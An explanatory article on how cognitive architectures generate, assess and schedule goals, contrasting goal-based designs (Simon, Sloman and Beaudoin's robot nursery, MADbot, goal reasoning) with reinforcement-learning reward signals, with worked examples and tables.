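# Goals in cognitive architectures for autonomous agents, and how they differ from reward signals

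## Goals, reward signals and the limits an agent works under

An autonomous agent is a system that senses its surroundings, acts on them and decides for itself much of what it will do next. Examples include people, other animals, robots and some software programs. Such an agent usually has several concerns and too little time for all of them, so it needs a way to produce goals, compare them, postpone some and drop others. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described this problem in the 1960s. The philosopher Aaron Sloman took it up in the late 1970s, and in the early 1990s he and his doctoral student Luc Beaudoin worked on it at the University of Birmingham. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns from a numerical score, uses a much simpler model in which that score represents everything the agent cares about. Researchers disagree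 about whether a single number can represent all of this.

### Agents, architectures and three uses of the word "goal"

Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, defines an agent as a being with a mind that pursues goals, and a cognitive architecture as the fixed part of that mind, while memories are the part that varies. In practice, "cognitive architecture" refers to the lasting organisation of an agent's mechanisms for perception, memory, motivation, planning and action, including how they interact. Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, considered the overall architecture the most important choice in designing a human-like agent, because it provides the context for questions about particular mechanisms.

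Rosenbloom deliberately defines a goal broadly, as anything the agent desires, including maximising a reward. Under this definition, every reinforcement learner has a goal by stipulation, which settles without argument whether maximising reward counts as having one. A narrower definition is more useful here: a goal is a state inside the agent that represents something to achieve, keep or avoid, and that helps control what the agent does.

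People also use the word "goal" for a designer's objective, which may exist only in the designer's head, and to describe behaviour from outside. In *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, Hobbs and Gordon use formal logic to describe how people ordinarily reason about minds, and they observe that people will treat even trees, volcanoes and hurricanes as agents. A chess program shows how the three uses can differ. Its author wants to learn something about human thought, and a spectator says that it is hunting the queen, but the program may contain only a stored instruction to find a move that wins a pawn. That instruction is a goal in the narrow sense because changing it may change the program's next move. The program would play the same way if the author's hopes or the spectator's opinion changed.

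In *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, Beaudoin, writing online as luccogzest, treats goals as one of three kinds of motivator, alongside standards and attitudes. A standard is a norm such as "keep promises". An attitude is a like or dislike, and it need not come with a goal. For example, someone can love a melody without wanting to hear it now.

Agents derive some goals from other goals. In Hobbs and Gordon's logical rule, if an agent has the goal *e2* and believes that *e1* causes *e2*, then, other things being equal, it will also have *e1* as a derived goal. For example, an agent that wants a light on and believes that flipping a switch will turn it on will also want to flip the switch. The rule applies even if the belief is false. It has exceptions because there may be many ways to bring about *e2*, and the agent need not want them all. The rule needs a goal as input, so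 it can't produce the first one. A goal that the agent did not derive as a means to another is a top-level goal.

Beaudoin illustrates a new top-level goal with a household robot that is vacuuming when it detects that its owner has collapsed. Summoning help is not a way of vacuuming. Whether a goal is top-level depends on how it arose, not on whether someone can name a broader goal that it serves. If the robot reasoned from a stored goal of keeping its owner safe, summoning help is a derived goal. If detecting the collapse produced the goal directly, the goal is top-level, even though an engineer can see its purpose.

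### Simon's problem

The psychologist Ulric Neisser argued in 1963 that computer programs do not think as people do, partly because human thinking serves many motives at once and is never wholly separate from feeling. Simon (1967) replied in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*. He accepted that most programs of the day ran under a single top-level goal, and tried to show how to build one that did not.

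Simon began from the claim that the human nervous system works more or less serially. In a tenth of a second it can operate on only a few familiar items, perhaps seven. The obvious way to run a serial machine is to nest routines inside one another. Simon's example is a routine for walking to the 1400 block of a street: walk a block, cross the intersection, check the number, and repeat. Walking a block is itself a routine made of left and right steps. Every step serves the top routine, so the machine is single-minded, while people are not.

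Simon first gave each routine a way to end, so that such a machine could serve several needs. A routine can stop because it has reached its goal, because it has got close enough (he called this "satisficing"), because it has used up its time, or because it has tried everything it knows. The machine can then work through its goals in a queue. This keeps an organism alive provided that its needs together take up only a small part of its time and that it senses each need early enough. Hunger, for example, has to begin while the body still has enough reserves to search for food. One goal can also have many conditions. In Simon's example, a gentleman satisfies his hunger while wearing a dinner jacket, using a knife and fork, and eating roast beef that he has paid for.

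A queue cannot handle matters that cannot wait, so Simon added an interrupt system. This system needs a process that monitors for them more or less continuously and the ability to suspend the current routine. He named three sources of interruption: sudden external events, bodily needs, and associations in memory, such as a thought that arouses anxiety. He identified much of what people call emotional behaviour with this system.

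His case for serial processing rested partly on the psychology of attention of the time. Modern computers can run many processes in parallel, but this does not remove the difficulty. Beaudoin and Sloman assumed from the start that their agent would monitor, plan and act concurrently, and it still runs short of time, helpers and information.

### The robot nursery

Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, turned the problem into a specification for a program. Their test case, which Sloman first sketched in 1986, is a nursery of robot babies. Fences and walls divide it into play areas, and ditches surround it. The babies wander about and can fall into a ditch, run out of battery, fall ill, or be injured by other babies, who become violent when an area is crowded. The nursery has one recharge point and an infirmary, which can treat about three babies at a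 time and heals them only while a nanny is present.

The nannies are simple robots. Most can carry one baby. They can see through fences but not walls, they cannot talk to one another, and they move to another section of the nursery only when ordered to. The only intelligent agent is the nursemaid, an immobile machine outside the nursery that receives signals from the nannies and sends them commands. Beaudoin and Sloman wanted to model a single mind, so they treated the nannies as the nursemaid's senses and limbs.

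Each signal carries an intensity, a sender and a description. When a baby nears a ditch, for example, a nanny reports the baby's position, with an intensity that rises as the distance shrinks. Beaudoin and Sloman work through a short episode:

- At time 12 the nursemaid notes that Area 2 holds four babies, one above the safe number. The signal has intensity 3.
- At time 14 a nanny reports a baby with a low battery, at intensity 4. The nursemaid deals with the crowding first, by having a nanny move a baby to Area 1, and then turns to the battery.
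- At time 16, while still thinking about the battery, it infers that an older baby has gone missing. This signal has intensity 5 and interrupts it.

The nursemaid asks every nanny for a view of its area and sets a reminder to search for the missing baby if it does not turn up. Then it goes back to the battery. The recharge point is in Area 4, and bringing the weak baby there would now overfill the area, so the nursemaid has one nanny bring that baby in and another take a different baby out. Meanwhile, a third baby's battery is running down, and the nursemaid is not attending to it. There is still no news of the missing baby, so the nursemaid sends a nanny to the one section it has not monitored.

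The nursery also illustrates different uses of "goal". Beaudoin and Sloman's objective as designers is for the nursemaid to keep as many babies as possible well. Within the nursemaid, they include a separate disposition to care for each baby, motivators for keeping the nannies running, and others that bear on its own thinking, such as a preference for solving urgent problems quickly.

The 1991 paper was a proposal, written while the program was still in progress, and it says that the specification was shaped to require features chosen in advance. So the nursery cannot prove that every agent needs this machinery, but it offers a way to work out what an agent needs if its world makes these demands.

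### What the limits demand

Beaudoin and Sloman listed six features of human motivation and two facts about its setting, each of which creates work for the agent.

| Constraint | Work it creates | In the nursery |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent motivators | Choosing between ends that do not come from one higher goal | The same baby needs the recharge point and the infirmary |
| Limited capacity to think and act | Deciding which goals to adopt, which to think about first, and what to do in what order | The nursemaid cannot usually plan and assess at once |
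| Activity open to interruption | Judging whether an interruption is worth it, and keeping a record of suspended work | A baby appears at the very edge of a ditch |
| No guarantee of a perfect solution | Stopping at a plan that is good enough | A few quick commands get a nanny moving |
| Actions that serve several purposes | Finding one action that helps with more than one goal | A strong nanny carries two babies in one trip |
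| New facts that bear on old plans | Knowing which actions serve which goal, so as to cancel the right ones | The baby has already wandered away from the ditch |
| Incomplete knowledge | Acting on plans with gaps and filling them in later | No nanny can see into an unsupervised section |
| Events that are too fast or beyond control | Having reflexes and rules of thumb ready | The babies keep moving while the nursemaid plans |

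*An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) studies planning agents programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. It similarly holds that an agent in an unpredictable environment must regularly check whether its current goals are the best ones to pursue.

The single fixed objective of keeping as many babies well as possible would not be enough to replace all of this. It ranks outcomes, so a nursery with nine healthy babies beats one with eight, but it does not settle which signal to consider first at time 16, how long to spend on the battery before issuing an order, or whether a half-finished plan is still worth resuming after the search. In principle the nursemaid could work these things out by treating each act of thinking as another action and calculating which would lead to the best result. But that calculation also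 takes time, and the nursemaid would need a way to decide when to stop it. Sooner or later it has to rely on quick, fallible rules that are not part of the objective.

Beaudoin sorts the processes that do this work into reactive, management and meta-management processes. Reactive processes respond immediately to a condition, as when a nursemaid sends a signal because a baby has come within a set distance of a ditch. Management processes assess goals, compare possible plans and schedule the work. Meta-management processes monitor the management processes. A nursemaid with meta-management might notice that it had switched between two rescues five times and finished neither. All these processes run concurrently and affect one another, rather than following a fixed sequence from perception to action. *Computational Modelling Of Motive-Management Processes* (Sloman, Beaudoin and Wright, 1994)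 describes the aim as coping with many motivators at once, which may be unrelated and are at different stages of processing, from those that have just appeared to those the agent is already acting on.

### Where reward comes in

In reinforcement learning, the agent and its environment take turns. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action according to its policy, a rule that leads from observations to actions. The environment changes, and the agent receives a new observation together with a single number, the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so as to raise the total reward that the agent can expect. That total is usually a discounted sum:

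G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many algorithms also learn to predict this sum from a given situation, so they can credit a good move long before its results arrive. A designer of the nursery might give the agent one point per step for every healthy baby, so a reward of 9 would mean that nine babies were well. The agent would have to rely on its observations and policy to tell which baby was near the ditch and decide what to do about it.

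Nothing in this loop limits what a policy may contain, and the case for reward rests on that. If sorting signals by urgency saves babies, then long enough training in a demanding enough nursery should produce a policy that does so, without anyone designing the sorting by hand. Training would then supply the quick rules that the objective left out. Rosenbloom mentions a thesis known as "Reward is enough", which he takes to imply that reinforcement learning suffices for intelligence. The closely related reward hypothesis is the proposal that maximising expected total reward captures all that people mean by goals and purposes.

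Beaudoin, in the luccogzest essay, grants that reward maximisation has been very fruitful in economics and machine learning but thinks it explains only part of motivation. People pursue knowledge, friendship, justice, status and much else, and these ends conflict and reorganise themselves over a lifetime. This variety does not prove much by itself, since a single reward could be the sum of many terms. Simon's suggestion is more specific. From experiments on latent learning, in which animals learn about their surroundings without any obvious reward, he concluded that learning requires knowledge of results but not reward as such. Motivation affects learning by directing attention, and reward and punishment, he wrote, "install and replace goal systems". On this account, reward acts on the goals that control behaviour, though Simon gave the idea only a few paragraphs and based it on a body of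 experiments that he himself called chaotic.

Nothing in Simon, Sloman or Beaudoin rules out using reward to train an agent that then has goals. The dispute is over the stronger claim that reward can replace goals and leave nothing for them to explain. Many trained systems keep acting after training ends, when they no longer receive reward. Something inside them then guides their actions, and it might be a set of goals in the narrow sense or only a very large stock of habits that earned reward during training.

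## Where an agent's goals come from

Hobbs and Gordon's rule cannot supply an agent's first goal. In most planning programs, a person supplies it. An agent that works alone for long periods, such as a Mars rover, also has to produce its own goals, using a mechanism called a goal generator. Researchers have designed goal generators in several ways. They disagree about whether an agent must expect some reward before it can acquire a new goal, and about whether its goals derive from reward even when it expects none.

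### From a trigger to a goal

A goal generator needs a trigger. In *Alarms*, Norman and Long gave a simulated warehouse agent small monitoring processes, called demons, that respond to particular events inside and outside the agent. One demon responds when a customer sends a message. If the message contains an order and the agent accepts it, the agent creates a specific goal, such as having that customer's fruit packed by 5 pm.

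The agent may not need to act on the goal yet, since fruit packed in the morning could spoil before the customer arrives. Norman and Long therefore give each goal an alarm, a number that rises over time. To set it, the agent estimates when it makes sense to start, how long the work will take and how much the goal matters. Suppose packing takes an hour and starting before 2 pm is pointless. The alarm might rise steadily from 3 at 2 pm to 9 at 4 pm, the latest the agent can start and still finish in time.

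Norman and Long deal with many generators producing goals at once by giving all the alarms the same threshold. The agent considers a goal only when the goal's alarm reaches that threshold, which is higher when the agent is busier. With a threshold of 5, the agent considers the packing at 2:40 pm. With a threshold of 8, it considers it at 3:40 pm, and with a threshold of 10, it never does.

Some goals recur without any decision. The warehouse agent might restock a product every Thursday and not think about that product for the rest of the week. Norman and Long call this replenishment. Once a goal exists, the planner treats it the same way regardless of its origin.

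Separate generators can also produce conflicting goals. Wassel and Thomason, in *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, represent a motive as a rule, such as "if the agent is hungry, eating soon is desirable", and give some rules priority over others. They describe a dieter who wants a slice of cheesecake exactly as much as he wants to keep to his diet. Their logic allows him either to eat the cake or to keep to the diet. A sensible person might order a low-calorie dessert, but the logic cannot produce that goal because no rule makes that dessert desirable. Wassel and Thomason leave this as an open problem. It affects any agent that only chooses among the goals its generators produce, because a good compromise may not be among them.

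### Generators that need no expected reward

In a 2009 note on what he called architecture-based motivation, Sloman described a very simple mechanism, built into an agent's architecture, that creates a goal when some condition holds. It works like a knee-jerk reflex, except that it produces a goal instead of a movement. The agent does not first predict that acting on the goal will bring it pleasure, points or any other benefit.

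In the robot nursery, for example, a rule might create the goal of moving a baby whenever one comes within a metre of a ditch. Only after the rule has created the goal can the nursemaid assess, postpone or reject it.

A generator of this kind is fast and can give an agent goals whose benefits the agent could never predict. A kitten that chases a piece of string does not know that the practice will help it hunt. Evolution could still have favoured the mechanism because earlier cats that chased things became better hunters. But such a mechanism will sometimes create pointless goals, so the agent needs other processes to reject them.

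*Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) describes an agent that chooses its goals by calculation, whereas Sloman relies on a reflex. The agent has motivations, which are standing concerns such as hunger or greed. Greed is not a goal, because it does not specify a state of affairs to bring about, but it can lead to the goal of robbing a bank. The agent keeps a store of possible goals, scores each possible set of them by its effect on the agent's motivations, and adopts the set with the highest score.

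An agent with ten stored goals would have 1,024 sets to compare. Luck and d'Inverno wrote a formal specification, not a working program, so they did not have to show how an agent could do this in time. They also do not explain where the stored goals come from, only how the agent chooses among them.

Luck and d'Inverno also recount an earlier idea of Sloman's about how an agent can acquire a new end by accident. The agent adopts a derived goal, which is a means to another goal, then loses the record of why it did so and goes on valuing the derived goal for itself. For example, someone might save for a house, give up on the house, and still feel that the savings must grow.

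### Thresholds in a Mars rover

In *Motivations for MADbot*, Coddington describes a working system, the Motivated And Goal Directed Robot, that generates goals from changing quantities. Her example is a rover that drives between waypoints and photographs objects. Four of its motivations each track one quantity: battery charge, time since the last panoramic image, free storage space, and distance travelled since the rover last checked its position. When a quantity crosses a fixed threshold, the motivation generates a goal. Two further motivations respond to failed actions and prompt the planner to look for a better plan.

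In her worked example, the rover starts with two goals from outside, each to photograph an object. The counter for the time since the last panorama starts at 0, with a threshold of 100. Four drives take 76 units of time, and calibrating the camera brings the counter to 96. Photographing the first object brings it to 116, over the threshold, so the motivation generates the goal of having a panoramic image. The planner changes the rest of the plan to include this goal. The rover takes the panorama, and the counter resets to 0.

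The rover's battery starts at 100 units, and the goal of recharging appears when the charge falls below a threshold of 40. On the way to the second object, the rover reaches waypoint 5 with exactly 40 units left. Waypoint 5 has a recharge point, but 40 is not below the threshold, so the rover drives on. The next drive leaves it with 30 units, which triggers the goal.

Wassel and Thomason object to thresholds, using the example of a robot that recharges when its battery falls below 50 per cent. If the robot is idle near a charger with its battery at 90 per cent, recharging would be sensible, but it has no reason to do so because its battery is above the threshold. They propose a rule that makes more charge desirable whenever the battery is less than full, with a priority that grows as the charge falls. The robot would then top up its battery when idle but wait when busy.

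Coddington found a more serious problem in this design. The planner has no information about how much charge each action uses, so a goal to recharge may arrive too late. The planner also often puts a new goal at the end of the plan, so the rover can run out of power before it recharges. She suggests using more cautious thresholds or forcing the planner to deal with such goals first.

She also tried a different design, in which the planner itself had to keep every quantity within its limits. She gave the problem to three planning programs. One reported that no plan existed, and another ran out of time after 30 minutes. The third found a plan that contained unnecessary actions but broke no limits. When she removed the recharge point at waypoint 5, that program failed too, unless she also let the rover take on more charge each time it recharged.

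The two designs give the rover different goals. With limits inside the planner, recharging is a derived goal, because the rover does it only to get a photograph. If nobody asks for a photograph, the rover has no goals and does nothing. With thresholds, recharging is a top-level goal, and the rover keeps recharging and taking panoramas after it has done everything the scientists asked. Coddington prefers a mixture, in which the planner would guard the battery and the rover's sense of position, where a mistake could end the mission, and thresholds would generate the goals to take panoramas and send back data.

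MADbot has little to help it choose when several thresholds are crossed at once. Coddington included a component for this in the design but left how it would work to later research.

### Goals that come from surprises

A threshold works only for a quantity that the designer thought of in advance. Goal reasoning is a line of research on agents that can think about their own goals and change them when something unexpected happens. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, describes its simplest model, goal-driven autonomy, as a cycle of four steps that runs while the agent carries out a plan:

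1. The agent compares what it observes with what it expected to observe at this point in the plan. A mismatch is a discrepancy.
2. It looks for an explanation of the discrepancy.
3. It formulates a goal in response to the explanation.
4. It adds this goal to those already waiting and chooses which one to pursue next.

Suppose the nursemaid has sent a nanny to put a baby in Area 1, and the baby is not there afterwards. If the nanny broke down on the way, the nursemaid needs the goal of sending another nanny. If the baby escaped through a gap in the fence, the nursemaid needs the goal of closing the gap, because a baby put back would only escape again. The observation is the same in both cases, so without explaining the baby's absence, an agent would have no basis for choosing between these goals.

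Goal reasoning can replace an agent's goal, whereas ordinary replanning keeps the goal and looks for another way to reach it. Aha reports that Cox (2018) expresses goal reasoning as a function, β(s, g) → g′, which maps the current state of the world s and the current goal g to a goal g′ that may be new.

According to Aha, an agent needs goal reasoning when a human operator is not always available to change its goal and its designer cannot list the right goal for every situation for it to look up. An underwater vehicle that may be out of contact for weeks is an example.

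Molineaux, Klenk and Aha presented an agent that works this way, ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*. In 2013 the same three researchers reported tests of goal reasoning in two simulations. An agent that could change its goal did better than both an agent that planned once at the start and one that kept replanning for its original goal. The most successful behaviour involved responding to causes the agent could not observe directly.

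ARTUE responds to events it did not predict, but its designers wrote the rules that link each kind of problem to a kind of goal. Other researchers have had agents learn these links. Aha mentions work by Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2013) in which an agent playing a strategy game learned by reinforcement which goal to select for each type of unit. In this system, reward trains the goal generator.

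### Testing a motivation system

An agent cannot tell from surprise alone which of many possible goals would suit it. Addison's *la VIDA* adds a model of human motivation to a goal-reasoning agent to help it choose. The agent is Alfred, a household robot that loses its family during a sea voyage and ends up on a deserted island. Its old goals, such as vacuuming the floor, no longer apply.

Alfred has an identity profile of roles, beliefs, five personality traits and ten values, most of them given as numbers. Each goal in its library has matching numbers and a utility from 0 to 20 for how much good the goal does. The motivation system ranks goals by their fit with the profile and their utility. When Alfred has too few goals, it takes the next best ones from the library. Addison points out that this mostly identifies existing goals rather than forming new ones.

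Addison tested Alfred with and without the motivation system. In each of 100 runs, the agent pursued up to seven goals, and she averaged the total utility it had gained after each one. The version with the motivation system did better overall.

Addison's ablation test removed the motivation system but also changed the environment, which an ablation test would normally keep the same. She ran the version without the motivation system in the family home, where it could choose between cleaning (utility 10), maintaining itself (13) and recharging (4). She ran the version with the motivation system on the island, which added cooking (17), farming (16) and exploring (6) to those three goals. The average utility is 9 for the home goals and 11 for the island goals. An agent with no motivation system that chose at random and always succeeded would therefore gain about 63 points from seven goals at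 home and 77 on the island.

So the experiment cannot show that the motivation system helped. Addison generated only one set of random utilities, and calls her results "far from conclusive". She suggests repeating the test with many sets, but more runs would help only if both versions also had the same goals in the same place. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, *La VIDA*, she also says the test suggests that the motivated agent pursues more useful goals.

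### Goals an agent sets in order to learn

Some agents set themselves goals for practice. A robot might pick a point and try to move its hand there because trying will teach it to control its arm, even if nothing at that point matters. It then has to decide which goals to practise, since it will learn nothing from the easiest ones and may learn nothing from the hardest.

An agent can choose its goals by following learning progress, the rate at which it is getting better at each goal. Suppose a robot has recently practised three tasks. Its success rate has stayed at 95 per cent for rolling a ball and risen from 20 to 45 per cent for stacking two blocks, and it has failed every time at juggling. The robot would continue with stacking, the only task at which it is improving. When it has mastered stacking and its success rate levels off, it moves to something else, and juggling may be worth trying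 again once its control has improved.

Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, note two limits of methods that choose goals only to train a skill. These methods do not explain how events in the world should lead the agent to one goal or another. They also leave the designer to decide what kind of thing a goal is about. For example, a robot can choose which hand position to aim for, but it cannot discover that hand positions are worth having goals about. A language model could widen the choice by describing new practice goals in words, but the agent would still need a way to tell whether it had achieved each one in order to measure its progress.

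Learning progress is a number the agent computes and tries to keep high, so this design is much closer to reward than Sloman's. The other designs use numbers differently or not at all.

| Design | Number behind a new goal | What the number does |
|---|---|---|
| Sloman's generator | None required | A condition creates the goal directly |
| MADbot | A quantity such as battery charge | Creates a goal when it crosses a threshold |
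| Luck and d'Inverno | Effect on the agent's motivations | Picks a set of goals from a store |
| Goal-driven autonomy | None required | A failed expectation starts the search for a goal |
| Learning progress | Recent change in success rate | Picks what to practise next |

MADbot's battery level is a number that matters for the rover's operation, but it is not a reward signal. The rover does not sum it over time, and no learning algorithm adjusts the rover to increase that sum.

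### Reward as the source of goals

Rolf and Asada think that goals come from reward, and that a goal summarises which states of the world reward favours. They define a goal as a set of states of the world that an agent, in a certain situation, wants to bring about by its own action and regards as equally good. For example, someone whose goal is to have a sandwich does not care about the exact temperature of the room. On this definition, maximising reward is not itself a goal, because there is no particular value at which the agent has achieved it.

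One argument that an agent's goals come from reward works by elimination. An agent could learn from a teacher who tells it the right answers, from patterns in its observations, or from reward. A teacher is outside the agent, so learning from one cannot explain how the agent develops goals on its own. Patterns show what tends to happen but not what is worth having, so only reward is left. The argument has some force for goals that an agent learns during its life, but it does not apply to a goal generator that the agent has from the start, which needs no learning signal.

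Rolf and Asada also give a mathematical argument. They consider an agent that finds itself in a context c, takes an action a and receives a reward r. They show how to write the reward in this form:

r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e_c(c) + e_a(a)

The function h maps the context to a goal, such as the position of a cup, and the function f maps the action to its outcome, such as the position of the hand. The first term is the negative squared distance between the goal and the outcome, so it is highest when they match. The last two terms depend only on the context or only on the action.

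These functions come from writing the reward as a weighted sum of products of features. The weights on the products that combine a context feature with an action feature form a matrix, which can always be split into two factors. One factor gives h and the other gives f. The squared distance also adds unwanted terms that involve only the context or only the action, and e_c and e_a correct for them. With suitable features, this method can approximate any continuous reward function to any degree of accuracy. It also works for a function that predicts future reward, if the agent already has one.

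The result is general, but there are infinitely many ways to split the matrix, so the reward does not determine the goals. For example, if c and a are single numbers, a reward of 2ca equals −(c − a)² + c² + a², which makes c the goal and a the outcome. It also equals −(2c − a/2)² + 4c² + a²/4, which makes 2c the goal and a/2 the outcome. Rolf and Asada prefer the version with the smallest leftover terms, which here is the first.

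Even in that version, the agent can earn more reward by missing its "goal". When c is 1, an action of 1 meets the goal exactly and earns a reward of 2, while an action of 3 misses it and earns 6, because the leftover term a² grows with the size of the action. The proof therefore shows that a description in terms of goals is always available, but not that the description always picks out something the agent has reason to achieve.

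Rolf and Asada's experiments give better evidence that the method can find useful goals. In one, they used 1.6 million recorded visits to Yahoo's front page to learn which of 49 news items to show each visitor. They estimated that their method would get more than 2.25 times as many clicks as a random choice. Using only each item's general appeal, without goals, already gave 2.06 times as many, although the goals did equally well when Rolf and Asada left general appeal out. Yahoo had removed the meaning of the visitor data, so nobody could tell what the learned goals were about.

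In the other experiment, which is easier to interpret, a simulated arm with three joints received a reward for having visually striking things close together in its field of view. Nobody told it to reach for anything, but the hand and an object were more striking together than either was alone, so bringing them together earned more reward. The method had to learn from the reward which of its inputs mattered. These included the object's position, the hand's previous position and random noise.

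Rolf and Asada ran five trials of a million steps each. The arm's internal goal came to track the object's position closely, and the hand eventually touched the object every time. The designers helped by supplying the positions as numbers, instead of making the arm find them in an image, and by deciding that a goal should have two dimensions. Still, the arm developed a goal that nobody had written down, from a reward that was not defined in terms of reaching.

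A designer could have produced much the same behaviour in Sloman's way, with a rule that creates the goal of touching any nearby object. If someone then changed the reward to be higher when the hand and the object were far apart, Rolf and Asada's arm would gradually learn different goals, but the arm with the rule would keep reaching because its goals do not depend on the reward.

### Is there a hidden reward behind every generator?

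A defender of reward can reply that reward explains where the rule came from. Kittens chase string because chasing helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Hunger exists because animals that did not look for food died. A trained agent has its goal generators because they raised its score during training. On this view, Sloman has only moved reward to an earlier time, and a goal that seems to have no reward is a proxy for one.

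Natural selection explains why goal generators are usually good for the animals that have them, which would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. It also helps predict which generators an animal will have. Someone who knew a cat's goals but nothing about hunting would not understand why those goals belong together.

An agent does not compute its selection history. A kitten does not store the number of offspring its ancestors had, or consult that number before chasing a string. The history explains why the kitten has a mechanism that makes it chase string, but explaining what the kitten does now requires describing the mechanism itself.

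The distinction is easy to check in MADbot. Coddington presumably had reasons for setting the battery threshold at 40, and those reasons correspond to the selection history. Changing her mind about them would not affect the rover's behavior unless she also changed the program. If she raised the stored threshold to 50, for example, the goal of recharging would appear when the rover arrived at waypoint 5, beside the recharge point, with 40 units left.

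A goal generator that once helped an animal's ancestors may do harm in new surroundings, but it will go on producing the same goals. People, for example, want cake just as strongly whether or not a taste for sugar is still good for them. Treating past reproductive success as the animal's real objective would wrongly predict that the generator stops producing these goals once they become harmful.

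This reply refutes the claim that every agent secretly pursues a reward, but it does not show that no agent does. Some agents predict reward and use the prediction to choose what to do, and Rolf and Asada refer to proposals that a system in the midbrain does something similar. If such a prediction has to rise before an animal acquires a goal, then reward is part of how the animal works now as well as part of its history. Testing this requires experiments on the animal, such as changing the prediction while holding everything else constant.

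Learning agents are harder to classify, because reward may still be changing their goal generators. While the strategy-game agent described by Aha is learning, a fall in reward can change which goal it gives a unit. Once its designers switch learning off, reward no longer affects that choice.

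## Judging a goal: importance, urgency, cost and opportunity

Once a generator has produced a goal, the agent has to decide how much attention and effort it deserves. Beaudoin and Sloman list four things the agent may need to assess: how much the goal matters, how delay affects it, what achieving it would cost, and whether the present situation lowers that cost. The agent usually makes these judgements by comparing the goal with others it could pursue.

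How thoroughly the nursemaid assesses a goal depends on the time available. If it can already see that a rescue is vital and urgent, it should spend its time planning the rescue rather than estimating how long the planning will take. When time or information is short, it uses rules of thumb. Beaudoin and Sloman distinguish these from insistence, an even quicker estimate of importance and urgency that affects whether the nursemaid considers the goal at all.

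### Importance

A goal has non-derivative importance if it matters to the agent for its own sake. Beaudoin and Sloman connect this kind of importance with character, including moral and aesthetic preferences, attitudes to other people and political ideals. A goal has derivative importance if the agent recognises it as a means to something else that matters.

A means can matter less than its end, because there may be other ways to reach the end. Suppose keeping a baby alive is worth 100 points to the nursemaid, and nanny C is certain to get the baby to the recharge point in time. If no other nanny is free, sending C is worth the full 100. If nanny D could do the job with a 95 per cent chance of success, sending C adds only 5 points, because the nursemaid could already expect 95 from sending D. If D then breaks down, the value of sending C goes back up to 100, although nothing about the baby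 has changed.

Muraven (2017), in *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation*, gives the example of someone who runs out of nails while building a shed, so buying nails becomes a priority. If the shop is shut, the builder might paint the trim or answer emails instead. The builder still wants the shed as much as before, but the best next step has changed twice.

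### Urgency, cost and opportunity

Terminal urgency is the time left before it is too late to achieve a goal. At a quarter to five, the goal of catching the five o'clock train has a terminal urgency of fifteen minutes. An agent also needs to know how long the goal will take to achieve. If the station is ten minutes away, the traveller has to leave within five minutes.

Gradual urgency applies to goals that an agent can achieve more or less well. In Beaudoin and Sloman's example, a student loses 5 points for each day that a paper is late. A paper that would have earned 70 points earns 55 if it is three days late, which is still worth having.

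Urgency can also rise and fall. Planting seeds is urgent in the right season, but once that season has passed, it isn't urgent again until the next one. In other cases, delay changes the chance of a loss but not its size. The longer a bicycle stands unlocked, the more likely someone is to steal it, but the owner loses the whole bicycle whenever the theft happens.

The cost of a goal includes the time needed to plan it, the resources needed to carry it out and any other goals the agent would have to give up. Beaudoin and Sloman point out that Prolog, a programming language based on logic, takes no account of cost. It works through its goals in a fixed order and cannot skip one for being too difficult unless a programmer adds a mechanism for that.

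An opportunity is a situation that lowers the cost of one or more goals. It can justify doing something minor first, such as recharging at a nearby charger before the battery is low.

### Three goals and one nanny

Suppose the nursemaid has three goals and one free nanny, which can carry one baby at a time. An older baby has a low battery, a younger baby is near a ditch, and the nursery's administrator has announced that new babies will soon arrive in Area 1, which is already full. The illustrative payoffs below favour the older baby because the nursemaid prefers older babies when other things are equal.

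| Goal | Payoff | Finish by | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge the older baby | 10 | Minute 9 | 5 minutes |
| Move the younger baby away from the ditch | 8 | Minute 4 | 3 minutes |
| Make space in Area 1 | 2 | Minute 2 | 2 minutes |

The nursemaid doesn't get the best result by starting with either the most important goal or the most urgent one, even if it skips any goal it can no longer achieve in time.

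| Rule | What the nanny does | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Highest payoff first | Recharges the older baby by minute 5, too late for the other goals | 10 |
| Nearest deadline first | Makes space by minute 2, cannot reach the ditch in time, recharges the older baby by minute 7 | 12 |
| Best schedule | Moves the younger baby by minute 3, recharges the older baby by minute 8 | 18 |

The best schedule leaves Area 1 crowded. The nanny cannot achieve all three goals, because together they need ten minutes and the last deadline is at minute 9. When all the tasks are available from the start and one worker does them one at a time, working in order of deadline will meet every deadline if any order can. The nearest-deadline rule fails only when the worker has to drop a task, as the nanny does here, because deadlines alone don't determine which task is best to drop.

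An opportunity could change the answer. Suppose making space in Area 1 would leave the nanny close to the ditch, so the rescue would take two minutes instead of three. The nanny could make space by minute 2, move the younger baby by minute 4 and recharge the older baby by minute 9, for a total of 20. The cost of the rescue therefore depends on what the nanny does beforehand.

Another simple rule is to rank goals by points per minute. This works in the original problem, because the rescue earns about 2.7 points a minute, the recharge 2 and making space 1. But if making space were worth 7 points, it would earn 3.5 a minute and come first. The nanny would then miss the rescue and earn 17 points, while the best schedule would still earn 18.

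The nursemaid could avoid such mistakes by checking every order in which it could pursue its goals. Three goals have only six orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, and the babies keep moving while it checks.

Simple rules can still do fairly well. *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance* (Wu, 2024) describes a computer game in which each round has six tasks with different points and deadlines. Each task takes five turns, and a player can usually finish only four of them. In simulations, always choosing the task with the nearest deadline earned on average 85 per cent of the best possible score, and always choosing the task worth the most points earned 82 per cent. An agent with little time might reasonably accept that loss.

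### Does an assessment have to be one number?

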